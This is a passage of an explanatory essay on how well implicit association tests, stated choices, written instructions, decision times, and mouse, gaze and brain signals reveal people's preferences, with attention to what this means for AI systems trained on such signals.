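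Average scores are steady, but that doesn't show that this theory is right, because averaging cancels out random errors whatever causes them. If 100 people's scores each have a margin of error of ±0.55, the margin for their average is ±0.055. Averages would be just as steady if bias were a lasting trait that the test measured badly. Pennington and colleagues quote critics of the theory who hold that implicit attitudes are "almost certainly" more characteristic of people than of situations.

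Averages can still be useful. Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, cite a study in which the average implicit evaluations of Black Americans in an area predicted police brutality there. But researchers may not need an implicit test for this. Inzlicht, in *Where were you when you first learned about implicit bias?*, discusses a paper arguing that well-designed self-reports match or outperform implicit measures, including at finding patterns of prejudice across communities.

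An AI developer could combine the clicks of a million people in the same way and get a very stable average. That average might accurately describe what a news site shows its readers, but an assistant couldn't learn from it what our reader wants.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Three large reviews have combined studies of how well IAT scores predict what people do. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) is the most favorable to the IAT. It covers 122 research reports with 14,900 participants, on subjects ranging from discrimination to shopping and close relationships. The average correlation with behavior, judgments and bodily responses was 0.274 for IAT scores and 0.361 for self-reports. Squaring these correlations shows that IAT scores explained about 8% of the variation and self-reports about 13%.

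Self-reports predicted behavior less well on socially sensitive subjects. In 32 samples concerning behavior between Black and White people, the IAT was the better predictor, as one would expect if people hide their prejudices from researchers but can't easily do so when their response times are measured. However, both measures predicted best where they agreed most closely, so the IAT was often most accurate where asking people would also have worked well.

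In 2013, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues published a less favorable review. They considered only studies of race and ethnicity, and found small correlations.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) is the third and largest review, with 217 reports and 36,071 participants, and extends to attitudes about subjects such as age, gender, sexuality and mental illness. Implicit and explicit measures each predicted behavior slightly, independently of the other, with standardized coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11 respectively. These coefficients are not directly comparable to the 2009 correlations because they exclude what the two measures share.

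The wide variation between studies is this review's most informative result. Kurdi and colleagues identified five features that went with higher correlations, such as use of the standard IAT and a close match between the attitude and the behavior. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 cases that had these features and 0.02 in six that lacked them. One study in the review related racial attitudes to tobacco use, though there is no obvious reason to expect a connection. A review's overall average therefore depends heavily on which studies it includes. The 0.37 comes from a small group of favorable cases, so it may not be the test's real accuracy either.

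Kurdi and colleagues also found that IAT scores were about equally related to behavior that people control and behavior that they don't, such as body language. This doesn't support the popular idea that implicit measures mainly predict uncontrolled behavior, and it weakens the case for using implicit signals to get past people's self-control.

Small samples made these questions harder to settle. The part of the 2009 review on behavior between groups covered 62 reports with 3,471 participants, or about 56 per report. In a sample that size, a correlation has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.27, as large as the average effect in that review.

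#### How measurement error shrinks correlations

Part of the problem is that both the test and the behavior are hard to measure reliably. If the errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose an attitude correlates with behavior at 0.40, and both the test and the measure of behavior have a reliability of 0.50. Researchers will then observe a correlation of 0.40 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.20. The observed scores explain 4% of the variation in behavior instead of 16%.

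Supporters of the IAT are right that low correlations don't prove that the underlying attitudes are unimportant, since measurement error can weaken a correlation. Psychologists can correct for that error when they estimate how strongly two things are related. But a system can use only the scores it has, and the correction doesn't make its prediction about any one person more accurate.

### Predicting what people say about themselves

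The largest comparison of indirect measures used a different kind of outcome, participants' answers to questions. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, analyzed 206,290 sessions from 120,882 volunteers at Project Implicit. Each session covered one of ten topics, such as race, age or weight, and used one of four indirect measures. Participants also answered five questions about their attitudes and 25 outcome questions, for a total of 250 outcomes across the ten topics.

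The single-category IAT was clearly the best of the four tests at predicting the outcomes and at adding to what self-reported attitudes predicted. It seems to have done better because it concerns only the stigmatized group, while feelings about the other group diluted the scores of the other three tests. So a researcher who uses the standard IAT might miss a relationship that another test would find.

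All the outcomes were self-reports, though, rather than observed behavior. Participants said which policies they supported, how they expected to feel with members of another group, and how much contact they had had with that group. The researchers had also replaced 17 items from an earlier version because they didn't reliably correlate with an IAT. That makes sense for comparing tests with each other, but it makes the outcomes a poor guide to how well such tests predict in general.

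### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

An *adversarial collaboration* is a study that researchers who disagree design and carry out together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) ran one on the IAT and related tests in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. The team included at least one author from each of the three reviews above. They gave 2,114 White Americans four indirect measures, four self-report measures of racial attitudes and four laboratory tasks that could reveal discrimination, one of which involved trusting a partner with money.

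The analysis used *structural equation models*, which estimate what several imperfect measures have in common. The models estimated one implicit attitude from the four indirect measures, one explicit attitude from the four self-reports, and one tendency to discriminate from the four tasks. This largely removes random errors, because they differ from one measure to the next.

Self-reports explained about 45% of the variation in the tendency to discriminate, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. Both sides agreed on these results but not on how much they matter. The indirect measures did predict something that the self-reports missed, but the improvement was small.

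The 45% describes an estimated tendency, not what anyone did in a particular task. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. If a single questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80 and a single task only 0.25, the observed correlation would be about 0.67 × √(0.80 × 0.25) = 0.30. These reliabilities are invented, but the tasks really were unreliable.

The same caution applies to the indirect measures. In *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points to the uncorrected correlations between scores on the standard race IAT and the four tasks, which were 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. Even at the highest correlation, IAT scores explain only 2% of the variation in one task.

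Some evidence suggested that indirect measures predicted better among people with low executive function (the ability to control their attention and impulses) and among those less motivated to control their prejudice. This fits the idea that automatic reactions have more influence when people don't restrain them. Implicit signals might likewise be more useful to an AI system for predicting what a tired reader will click on, but predicting the click would not show that the reader wanted to be guided by it.

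Self-reports did surprisingly well on race, where the 2009 review found them weakest. The new study is far larger than most of the earlier ones and used several good questionnaires at once. But self-reports may also have matched behavior partly because people who want to appear unprejudiced can both give fair answers and act fairly in a laboratory task. The collaborators all think the next step is to test whether the results hold outside the laboratory, in organizations where people have to answer for their decisions.

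### Do the tests add anything to asking?

The 2.5% figure is the strongest recent evidence that indirect measures reveal something people's statements leave out, but two critics who reanalyzed the data doubt that they do.

*On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* (Feraco, 2025) starts with a simulation of 1,000 people who each have a single racial attitude that affects their behavior. A questionnaire measures this attitude fairly well, and a reaction-time test measures it less well. Both are statistically significant predictors of behavior when used together, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.10. The test improves the prediction because it is a second noisy measurement of the same attitude, but a researcher might conclude that it had found a separate, hidden one.

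Incremental validity makes a second measurement useful to a developer who only wants better predictions, although a longer questionnaire might do as well. But better prediction is not enough to show that the measurement has found something people can't or won't report.

The 2026 study guarded against the simplest form of this error by using several measures of each variable. But Feraco objects that its model assumed two separate attitudes from the start. He added a general racial attitude underlying both. The part of the implicit attitude that this general attitude didn't explain then had a coefficient of about 0.09, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The corresponding part of the explicit attitude had one of about 0.60. His result isn't decisive either, because two narrower attitudes aren't enough to fully determine the general one. The figures therefore depend on further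 assumptions, and the coefficient of 0.09 could still reflect a real effect.

Schimmack objects to the tests themselves. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, he points out that the study's implicit attitude came almost entirely from two of the four indirect measures, the standard IAT and the single-category IAT. Less than 1% of the variation in the priming task reflected it. The two IATs are nearly the same task, so a person who is cautious or good at switching between rules will get similar scores on both, and in the model, everything the two scores had in common counted as attitude.

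He compares this to two thermometers left in the sun. They agree with each other better than with one in the shade, but that doesn't make them more accurate. As evidence, he notes that the IAT agreed strongly with a very similar test yet predicted behavior no better than the affect misattribution procedure did.

The estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It was 0.41 in the published model, but rose to about 0.74 when Schimmack assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid. A model with a single attitude also fitted the data very well once he allowed for the similarity between particular measures. He concludes that the IAT mostly gives people a distorted version of what they could have reported themselves. In *Open Science Requires Open Admission of Mistakes* (2026), he criticizes the researchers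 and the journal for not correcting what he considers a plain error.

Schimmack made the general case against the IAT before this study, and Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied in 2021. According to the editorial, they argued that a high correlation between implicit and explicit measures doesn't count against the IAT, because established theories expect the two to overlap. This reply is reasonable, though limited, because two things can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and shoe size are. Even Schimmack's estimate of 0.74 has a 95% range of 0.56 to 0.92, which excludes a perfect correlation.

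It is unclear how useful the part of an IAT score that is separate from self-reports is, since it predicts little in both the published model and the reanalyses. Even on the favorable estimate, an assistant that has already asked good questions would gain very little from adding a test like this one.

### Changing the score

If implicit associations cause behavior, changing the associations should change what people do. In 2019, Forscher and colleagues reviewed experiments that tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. The editorial reports that the effects were often weak (less than 0.30 standard deviations) and changes in scores did not necessarily lead to changes in behavior. Another review it cites found that the effects rarely lasted more than a couple of days.

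The experiments may have been too weak to show whether the associations affect behavior, though this result is often taken as proof that they don't. Schimmack puts the effect of the implicit attitude on discrimination in the 2026 study at about 0.16. If that estimate were entirely causal, a change of 0.30 standard deviations in the attitude would change behavior by about 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 7,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

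The result still matters to anyone who wants to train a system on such a signal, because a signal can correlate with something important even if changing the signal doesn't change that thing. An assistant that learned to improve its users' implicit reactions to serious news might succeed on that measure without changing their reading habits.

### Reward history and reasoning

Some psychologists have used ideas from reinforcement learning to explain how implicit and explicit evaluations differ. A *model-free* learner keeps a running value for each action and updates it only after taking that action. A *model-based* learner also remembers what each action leads to, so it can work out the consequences of a change without experiencing them.

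In three studies with 2,354 participants in total, Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji tested which kind of learning affects each type of evaluation. Participants chose between members of two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. For example, choosing a Laapian might always lead to a horizontal bar and a gain of five points, and choosing a Niffian to a vertical bar and a loss of five. In the crucial condition, participants then saw the bars without choosing anyone, and the horizontal bar now brought a loss.

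A model-free learner would still like Laapians. If it moves its estimate halfway toward each new reward, the value of choosing a Laapian rises from 0 to 2.5, then to 3.75, and approaches 5. The second phase doesn't change this value, because the learner doesn't choose any Laapians then. A model-based learner would reason that Laapians are now a bad choice, because they lead to the horizontal bar, which now loses points.

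Participants' reported feelings about the groups reflected both kinds of learning. Their IAT scores reflected only the history of rewards, not the reasoning. This remained true when participants saw the new outcomes more often, and when the original rewards came only 75% of the time.

This experiment gives a clearer reason than the correlations do to expect implicit and explicit evaluations to differ. Suppose our news reader has enjoyed a gossip site for years and then learns that it invents its stories. The reader may immediately say they no longer want it, but their implicit evaluation may stay favorable until they enjoy reading the site less. A system that relied on the implicit evaluation would be using out-of-date information.

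The finding is limited because the groups were imaginary and the participants had known about them for only a few minutes. Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji also cite many experiments in which verbal instructions alone changed implicit evaluations, so these evaluations can respond to some things people have been told but haven't experienced. Implicit evaluations also vary with hunger, thirst and nicotine cravings. The participants seem to have failed specifically to carry a change in one step of a sequence back to the step before it, which people have to do to turn a new fact about consequences into a new preference.

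### From test scores to clicks

The weakness of the IAT doesn't show that clicks are weak evidence, because the two differ in what they record and how they are used. In an IAT, every key press has a correct answer, and the attitude is supposed to show only in the timing, whereas a reader who clicks on an article is choosing something for their own purposes. Companies also mostly use clicks to predict further clicks, so the measure is much closer to what it predicts than when researchers use reaction times to predict how someone will treat a stranger.

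Clicks are also far more plentiful. Suppose a single click has a reliability of only 0.05 as a measure of someone's tastes. A hundred clicks would then have a reliability of about 0.84, by the same formula that gives eight IATs a reliability of 0.89. IATs could provide comparable data only if people were willing to take one every week.

But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and Schimmack's two thermometers show why that matters. Clicks and viewing time may agree because both are higher for articles the site put at the top of the page. More data would make the agreement look more convincing without removing the shared error. A developer could check by randomizing the order of articles, or by testing whether the two signals predict something that doesn't depend on the page, such as which articles readers recommend to a friend a week later.

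The IAT's problems apply more directly to signals based on timing than to signals from the brain or face. If a chatbot treated a slow reply as a sign of doubt, it could easily confuse doubt with caution, as the IAT seems to. Interpreting the delay would require knowing how quickly the person usually replies and whether their delays are consistent from day to day. Brain and face signals raise similar questions about reliability, but the IAT results can't answer them.

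Developers can also learn from the dispute about incremental validity. Suppose a company predicts whether subscribers will renew by asking them a single question, then adds their clicks and gets a better prediction. This doesn't show that the clicks reveal what subscribers won't admit, because a single question is a poor measure, and three more questions might have improved the prediction just as much. The 2026 collaboration made a fairer comparison by using four self-report measures, and it found that asking people worked much better than timing their responses, even on a subject where many have a reason to lie.

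## Experiments that set choices against words

If choices are a better signal than reaction times, they may also be a better signal than words. The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* by having 267 US adults teach an AI agent how to choose between lotteries, once by making choices and once by writing instructions.

### Lottery choices and written instructions

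Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they made 13 more choices. Ellis and Huang gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's first 13 choices or their instructions, and counted how many of the later choices it predicted correctly. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because either agent's picks could determine their bonus.

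| What the agent knew about the participant | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and instructions is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a correct prediction over 13 questions. It appeared in every type of question, and the results were similar with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude.

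Two choices worked as well as the instructions if the questions were informative. Easy questions helped less, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way. A standard economic model that estimated each person's dislike of risk and allowed for random mistakes matched 75% of the later choices. So older methods can extract the same information from the choices as the language model did.

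The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write, not because words can't describe such preferences. Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices they were based on. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own instructions, and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. But the result depends on which model writes the descriptions, since GPT-5.4's reached only 71%.

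Choices produced the more accurate agent for 46% of participants and instructions did for 28%, with the two tied for the rest. People whose preferences don't fit the standard theory of choice under risk gained most from choices. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Under the standard theory, they should still choose the $30, but many people switch to the $40.

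Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general kind per person. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. With each reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions, but by only 2.6 points for the agent given choices. A person whose attitude to a prize depends on whether it is certain has more to explain in their instructions, and may not have noticed the pattern.

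Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Each picked one of the two agents to act for them, and when the agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably above chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference and were often wrong about which agent was more accurate. A company therefore can't find the better method just by letting users pick, though it could test both on a few choices withheld from both agents.

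#### The later choices as a criterion

This experiment measured how well participants' choices and instructions predicted similar choices they made later. Choices did slightly better, but that can't show that they express people's values better. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout", then gets nervous and picks the safer lottery. The instruction then counts as a wrong prediction. But the participant might still want the agent to follow it, because the agent doesn't get nervous.

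The design also favored choices because many of the later questions were slightly altered versions of earlier ones. Instructions might have done relatively better if the agent had faced a new kind of decision, such as choosing insurance.

Lotteries are also a setting where few people have anything to hide. Ellis and Huang point out that evaluating an agent is harder when temptation or the wish to look good makes a person's choices differ from their words, because the person's true preference may then be unclear.

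### Moral choices, imagined and real

Moral decisions are one such setting. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed 192 students two cages of mice wired to an electroshock machine. They told each student that in 20 seconds five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about this situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. Of the students who faced the real cages, 16% did not press it.

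All the students had also rated ten standard moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship. For real mice the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. The ratings did predict how quickly students pressed the real button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Their stated principles seem to have affected how they experienced the decision, though not clearly what they chose.

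The study doesn't establish that stated judgments predict other stated judgments better than they predict actions. Only the first link was statistically significant, but Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result next to a non-significant one doesn't show that the two differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study couldn't settle whether the two differ. It had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

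The gap between 34% and 16% doesn't have this problem, but its meaning is uncertain. On average, students estimated a 55% chance that no shock would come, so for many of them the real choice was partly hypothetical too. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral dilemmas, also objects to reading the gap as a change in moral reasoning. People may weigh the options the same way in both versions but be more willing to act when the cages are in front of them.

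#### Later experiments

Bostyn and colleagues then replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third person. This time, participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

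Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third changed their choice the second time. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first choice did not help predict the second. Many of those who switched explained that they wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they spared whoever had already suffered. To someone who saw only the button presses, their choices might have seemed random. A past choice can therefore be weak evidence about the next one when it has changed the situation, and here people's explanations showed what had changed.

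Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that hypothetical answers can help predict real choices years later. He asked 301 people who had answered trolley questions four to five years earlier to decide which of other participants' $1 bonuses a trolley would destroy. Those who had consistently minimized deaths in the hypothetical cases were more likely to minimize lost bonuses. Those who had failed to act when acting would have saved more lives were also more likely to fail to act when acting would have saved more bonuses.

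Some of this consistency may reflect careful reading rather than values. In several of the scenarios the side track was empty, so a participant who did nothing destroyed bonuses without benefiting anyone. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking did this less often.

Even a perfect measure of behavior would not always be the right thing for an AI to learn from. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared real and hypothetical decisions about hurting someone for money. According to Bostyn and colleagues' summary, people were more willing to cause harm when the money was real. An assistant that learned from the real decisions would predict its user better. But many users would presumably prefer that it learn from what they said, because that is how they think they ought to behave.

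### What people say they would pay

Economists have measured the gap between words and deeds most thoroughly with prices. They ask people what they would pay for something, such as protecting a forest, and compare the answers with what people pay when the offer is real. They call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), an older analysis of 28 studies, found a smaller typical gap. The median ratio of stated to actual values was 1.35, though a few ratios were far higher.

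The two figures need not conflict. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 6. The median is 1.35, but the average is 2.25 because one ratio is so high. If the real data are like this, most answers are only somewhat inflated, but an assistant that took every answer literally would occasionally be very wrong.

How much the bias matters depends on what the assistant has to decide. If someone says they would pay $20 for one pair of headphones and $10 for another, and both figures are double what they would actually pay, the assistant can still tell which pair they prefer. But if it bought the first pair for $15, it would overspend, because that pair is worth only $10 to them.

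Uneven inflation is worse because it can also reverse the order of a person's preferences. Suppose the same person says they would donate $20 to a park and pay $15 for a book. If they overstate the donation by a factor of 2 and the book by a factor of 1.2, they would actually give $10 to the park and pay $12.50 for the book. An assistant could correct for this by comparing a few of the person's statements with real purchases. It is unclear whether it should, because $20 may be what this person thinks they ought to give.

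Some gaps between words and choices have causes other than bias. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers experiments that measure preferences between a safer and a riskier lottery in two ways, by asking people to choose one and by asking them to put a value on each. The paper calls it an *apparent* inconsistency when the share of people who choose the safer lottery differs from the share who value it above the riskier one.

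Random errors alone could produce such an apparent gap. Suppose 80% of people prefer the safer lottery, but people choose the wrong lottery 10% of the time and give the wrong one the higher value 30% of the time. Then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% choose the safer lottery, while only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% value it more. The gap is 12 points, although nobody's preferences differ between the two tasks.

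### What decision time adds

A developer needs to know something about such errors to account for them, and the time people take to decide can help. People usually decide faster when one option is much better. This holds for questions with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favorite colors. A faster choice therefore suggests a stronger preference.

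*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how to use this regularity to recover preferences from inconsistent choices. A person may choose one option more often but prefer the other. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on 60 days out of 100. Tea might seem better by 1 unit on those 60 days, and coffee better by 3 units on the other 40. Tea's average advantage is then (60 × 1 − 40 × 3) / 100 = −0.6, so on average they like coffee more. The choices alone can't rule this out, and economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that errors are symmetric.

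Decision times offer a check. If coffee really is far better on those 40 days, the person should choose it quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person likes tea at least as much as coffee, whatever the shape of the errors, if for every time *t*

*F*(coffee, *t*) ≤ [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *F*(tea, *t*).

Here *p* is the probability of choosing tea, and *F*(tea, *t*) is the share of tea choices that the person makes within *t* seconds. With *p* = 0.6, the factor in brackets is 1.5, so if 20% of the tea choices come within one second, at most 30% of the coffee choices may. With 60 tea choices and 40 coffee choices, that is 12 tea choices and at most 12 coffee choices. At every time *t*, the person must have made at least as many tea choices as coffee choices. The person with strong coffee days fails this test because their 40 quick coffee choices come first. Failing doesn't prove that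 they prefer coffee, only that we can't yet conclude that they prefer tea.

#### Options the person has never compared

If errors are symmetric, decision times can also reveal which of two options a person prefers, even if they have never chosen between them. Someone who picks juice over tea slowly and juice over coffee quickly probably likes tea more than coffee, because the slower choice suggests that they like tea almost as much as juice.

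If the person picks juice with probability *p*, the right measure is the time within which they make a fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* of their juice choices, rather than their average time, which would not be reliable. That is the fastest quarter when *p* = 0.8, and the fastest two-thirds when *p* = 0.6. With symmetric errors, juice's lead exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. This cut-off is therefore the time a decision takes when the lead is exactly twice its average, so a longer time means a smaller average lead.

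The method can also predict how often the person would pick tea over coffee, if we make the stronger assumption that errors have the same distribution for every pair of drinks.

#### Limits of the method

The method assumes that a larger difference in value always makes a choice faster. It still works with some extra noise in the times, as long as the noise comes from an independent source and doesn't systematically reverse the pattern. It should therefore be less affected than attitude tests by a person who is slow at everything. But it could easily give a wrong result on a news page. If readers see the top headline first, they may click on it more often and sooner, and the headline would pass the test whether or not they prefer it.

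Decision times also can't distinguish preferences from temptation, though they can distinguish preferences from random errors. The canteen customer who finds cake hard to resist might take it quickly, and the method would treat that as a preference for cake.

Decision times are useful for AI mainly because they give information about how strong a preference is, which pairwise ratings leave out. Researchers have begun to use them when training systems on people's preferences. A developer would first have to separate the time raters spend deciding from the time they spend reading, because they take longer over long answers even when the choice is obvious.

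### Asking when choices and reasons conflict

An assistant that has both a person's choices and their instructions needs a way to handle conflicts between them. In the lottery experiment, the agent with the choices and the agent with the instructions disagreed on 25% of questions. One of them had to be right each time, so the three-point lead in overall accuracy for the agent with the choices implies that it was right in only about 56% of disagreements.

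Ellis and Huang also gave one agent both kinds of information. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Neither model asked what the user wanted. Ellis and Huang link the gap to differences in how the two companies train their models.

Another approach is to treat a conflict between people's choices and their words as a reason to ask them about it. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, developed a method for this with data from a 2020 survey on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, such as letting the market decide or having the municipality take the lead, and 876 of them also explained at least one of their choices in writing. Annotators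 marked which values the explanations mentioned, and the analysis used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

The simplest version of the method ranks a person's values from their points alone. It links a value to an option if at least 20 explanations in the whole survey connected them, then scores each value by adding up the points the person gave to its linked options. Three options are linked to leadership, so someone who gives them 10, 20 and 30 points scores 60 for leadership. But cost-effectiveness is linked to all six options, so everyone scores 100 for it, and it ranks first or joint first whatever they choose.

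The full version gives priority to people's explanations. If someone supports an option and mentions only cooperation, the method removes that option's links to any higher-ranked values they didn't mention. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If that is right, a person's values should show up in the reasons they give, at least when they have thought about the choice.

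Two evaluators read participants' points and explanations, and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The full version matched the evaluators' judgments 2.64 times as often as the version based on points alone. The version based on explanations alone did nearly as well as the full version.

This is weaker evidence for words than it seems. The points-based version was a weak baseline because of how it treats cost-effectiveness. The two evaluators also agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and the figure of 2.64 comes from those 122. Most importantly, they had the explanations in front of them, and nobody checked their judgments with the participants. In both studies, the signal that most resembled the scoring criterion did better. Choices did better when Ellis and Huang scored both signals against later choices, and reasons did better when Liscio and colleagues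 scored both against a reading of people's reasons.

#### Whom to ask

Liscio and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding whom to ask. A language model labeled the values in people's explanations, and the rule selected the participants whose points and explanations gave the most different value rankings. The system would ask them whether it had understood their explanations, and learn from their corrections. The rule worked no better than selecting participants at random.

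One likely reason is that the rule mostly picked people who had written very little. Their explanations left most of the values tied, and a ranking with that many ties is far from any definite ranking even when there is no real conflict between them. Large differences were also common, which made inconsistency a poor guide to whom to ask. The average distance between a person's two rankings was 8 on a scale that runs to 20, equivalent to reversing four of the ten possible pairs of values.

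The test was also a simulation that used existing annotations in place of participants' replies, so it could show only whether corrections help a system read text. Liscio and colleagues distinguish misreadings from genuine conflicts, where the system has understood someone correctly but their points and reasons still don't match. They suggest that in a conflict the system could help the person reflect, and let them change their points or add to their explanation.

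In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea, called *alignment dialogues*, in which the person and the system work out what the person wants by talking about it. For example, someone who backed a subsidy for solar panels but wrote only about saving money could say whether they also cared about the environment, or whether the system had assumed so only because other supporters did.

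## Learning from gaze, faces and brain activity

Talking with an assistant takes time, and some people can't speak or type. So researchers have tried to train AI systems on mouse movements, gaze, facial expressions, brain activity and other signals that people give off as they read or watch something.

Nearly all of this research follows the same steps. Researchers record a signal and label each stretch of it, for example as "liked" or "disliked". They train a *decoder*, a program that predicts the label from the signal. Then they turn the decoder's predictions into a reward for another AI system.

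What the decoder learns depends on who supplies the labels. Suppose our news reader wears a headset that records brain activity. If the reader marks each article as liked or disliked, the decoder learns to predict those marks. If an editor instead labels serious articles "good" and gossip "bad", the same recordings train the decoder to tell serious articles from gossip. It could be 95% accurate even if the reader hates serious news, because it only needs the reader's brain activity to differ between the two kinds of article, whichever kind the reader prefers.

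### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues had 59 paid workers question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. A website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 of the 1,336 interactions, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred, so the labels were the workers' own stated judgments.

Models that used only the text predicted these preferences about 55% of the time, little better than a coin flip. Adding mouse and gaze data raised the figure to 64%, but part of this gain is probably an artifact. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features (measurements such as reading time) using all the data, including the preferences they later tested on. When there are many irrelevant features, a few will match the test answers by chance, and this procedure tends to keep them. A version without the selection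 step reached 61%. Part of that six-point gain may come from a difference in model type, because the main comparison has no text-only model of the same type as the one that used mouse and gaze data.

Mouse data was more informative than gaze because long answers don't fit in their boxes. Workers have to move the mouse over an answer to scroll through it, so the mouse data shows how far they read, and people tend to finish answers they like. On short answers, which need no scrolling, the mouse followed the eyes only weakly and the model relied more on gaze. Some of the features also cover the time when workers were filling in their ratings. A worker who has already decided that the left answer is better might leave the mouse there, and its position would then partly reflect the decision instead of the reading that led to it.

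Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models to give the kinds of answers each set of preferences favored. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, scored the models' answers from before and after this training on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Workers' own ratings | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions that used gaze but not the mouse | 0.11 |
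| Predictions that used the mouse but not gaze | 0.35 |
| Predictions that used both | 0.19 |

Mouse data clearly helped. Adding gaze cut the gain almost in half, even though the decoder with both signals predicted preferences slightly better. Chang and colleagues suspect that this decoder had fitted noise in the webcam data. Whatever the cause, the result shows that predicting the labels slightly more accurately does not necessarily improve training.

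The workers' own ratings did no better than text. This is some evidence against stated judgments, but the comparison was uneven because the other methods gave more weight to confident predictions and the ratings came with no measure of confidence. In addition, an AI system judged the results instead of the workers. In a small check with 30 prompts, human raters saw more improvement from training with both signals than from training with text alone, though they agreed with each other only weakly.

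The answers were about 11% shorter after training with mouse data, even though one might expect this kind of training to reward answers that take longer to scroll through. A more practical problem is that the decoder can score an answer only after somebody has read it while being recorded, so a developer would need new readers for each round of training.

#### The last glance

With better equipment, gaze predicts choices more accurately. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory eye tracker while 30 people each made 60 choices between two AI-generated pictures. In the last second before people pressed a key, their gaze moved toward the picture they were about to choose. The last picture they looked at predicted the choice 76% of the time. Since people were about to reveal their preference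 anyway, their gaze revealed little that was hidden.

Without the last glance, gaze features still predicted 68% of choices. People looked at the chosen picture slightly longer than the other one (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often, but which picture they looked at first did not predict their choice.

The finding about confidence seems more useful. People who were unsure switched between the pictures more often. Predicting whether a choice was confident or uncertain from the number of switches was right 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. A developer could use this to give less weight to uncertain ratings. But asking raters how sure they are might work as well, and that is how Papadopoulos and colleagues got their labels.

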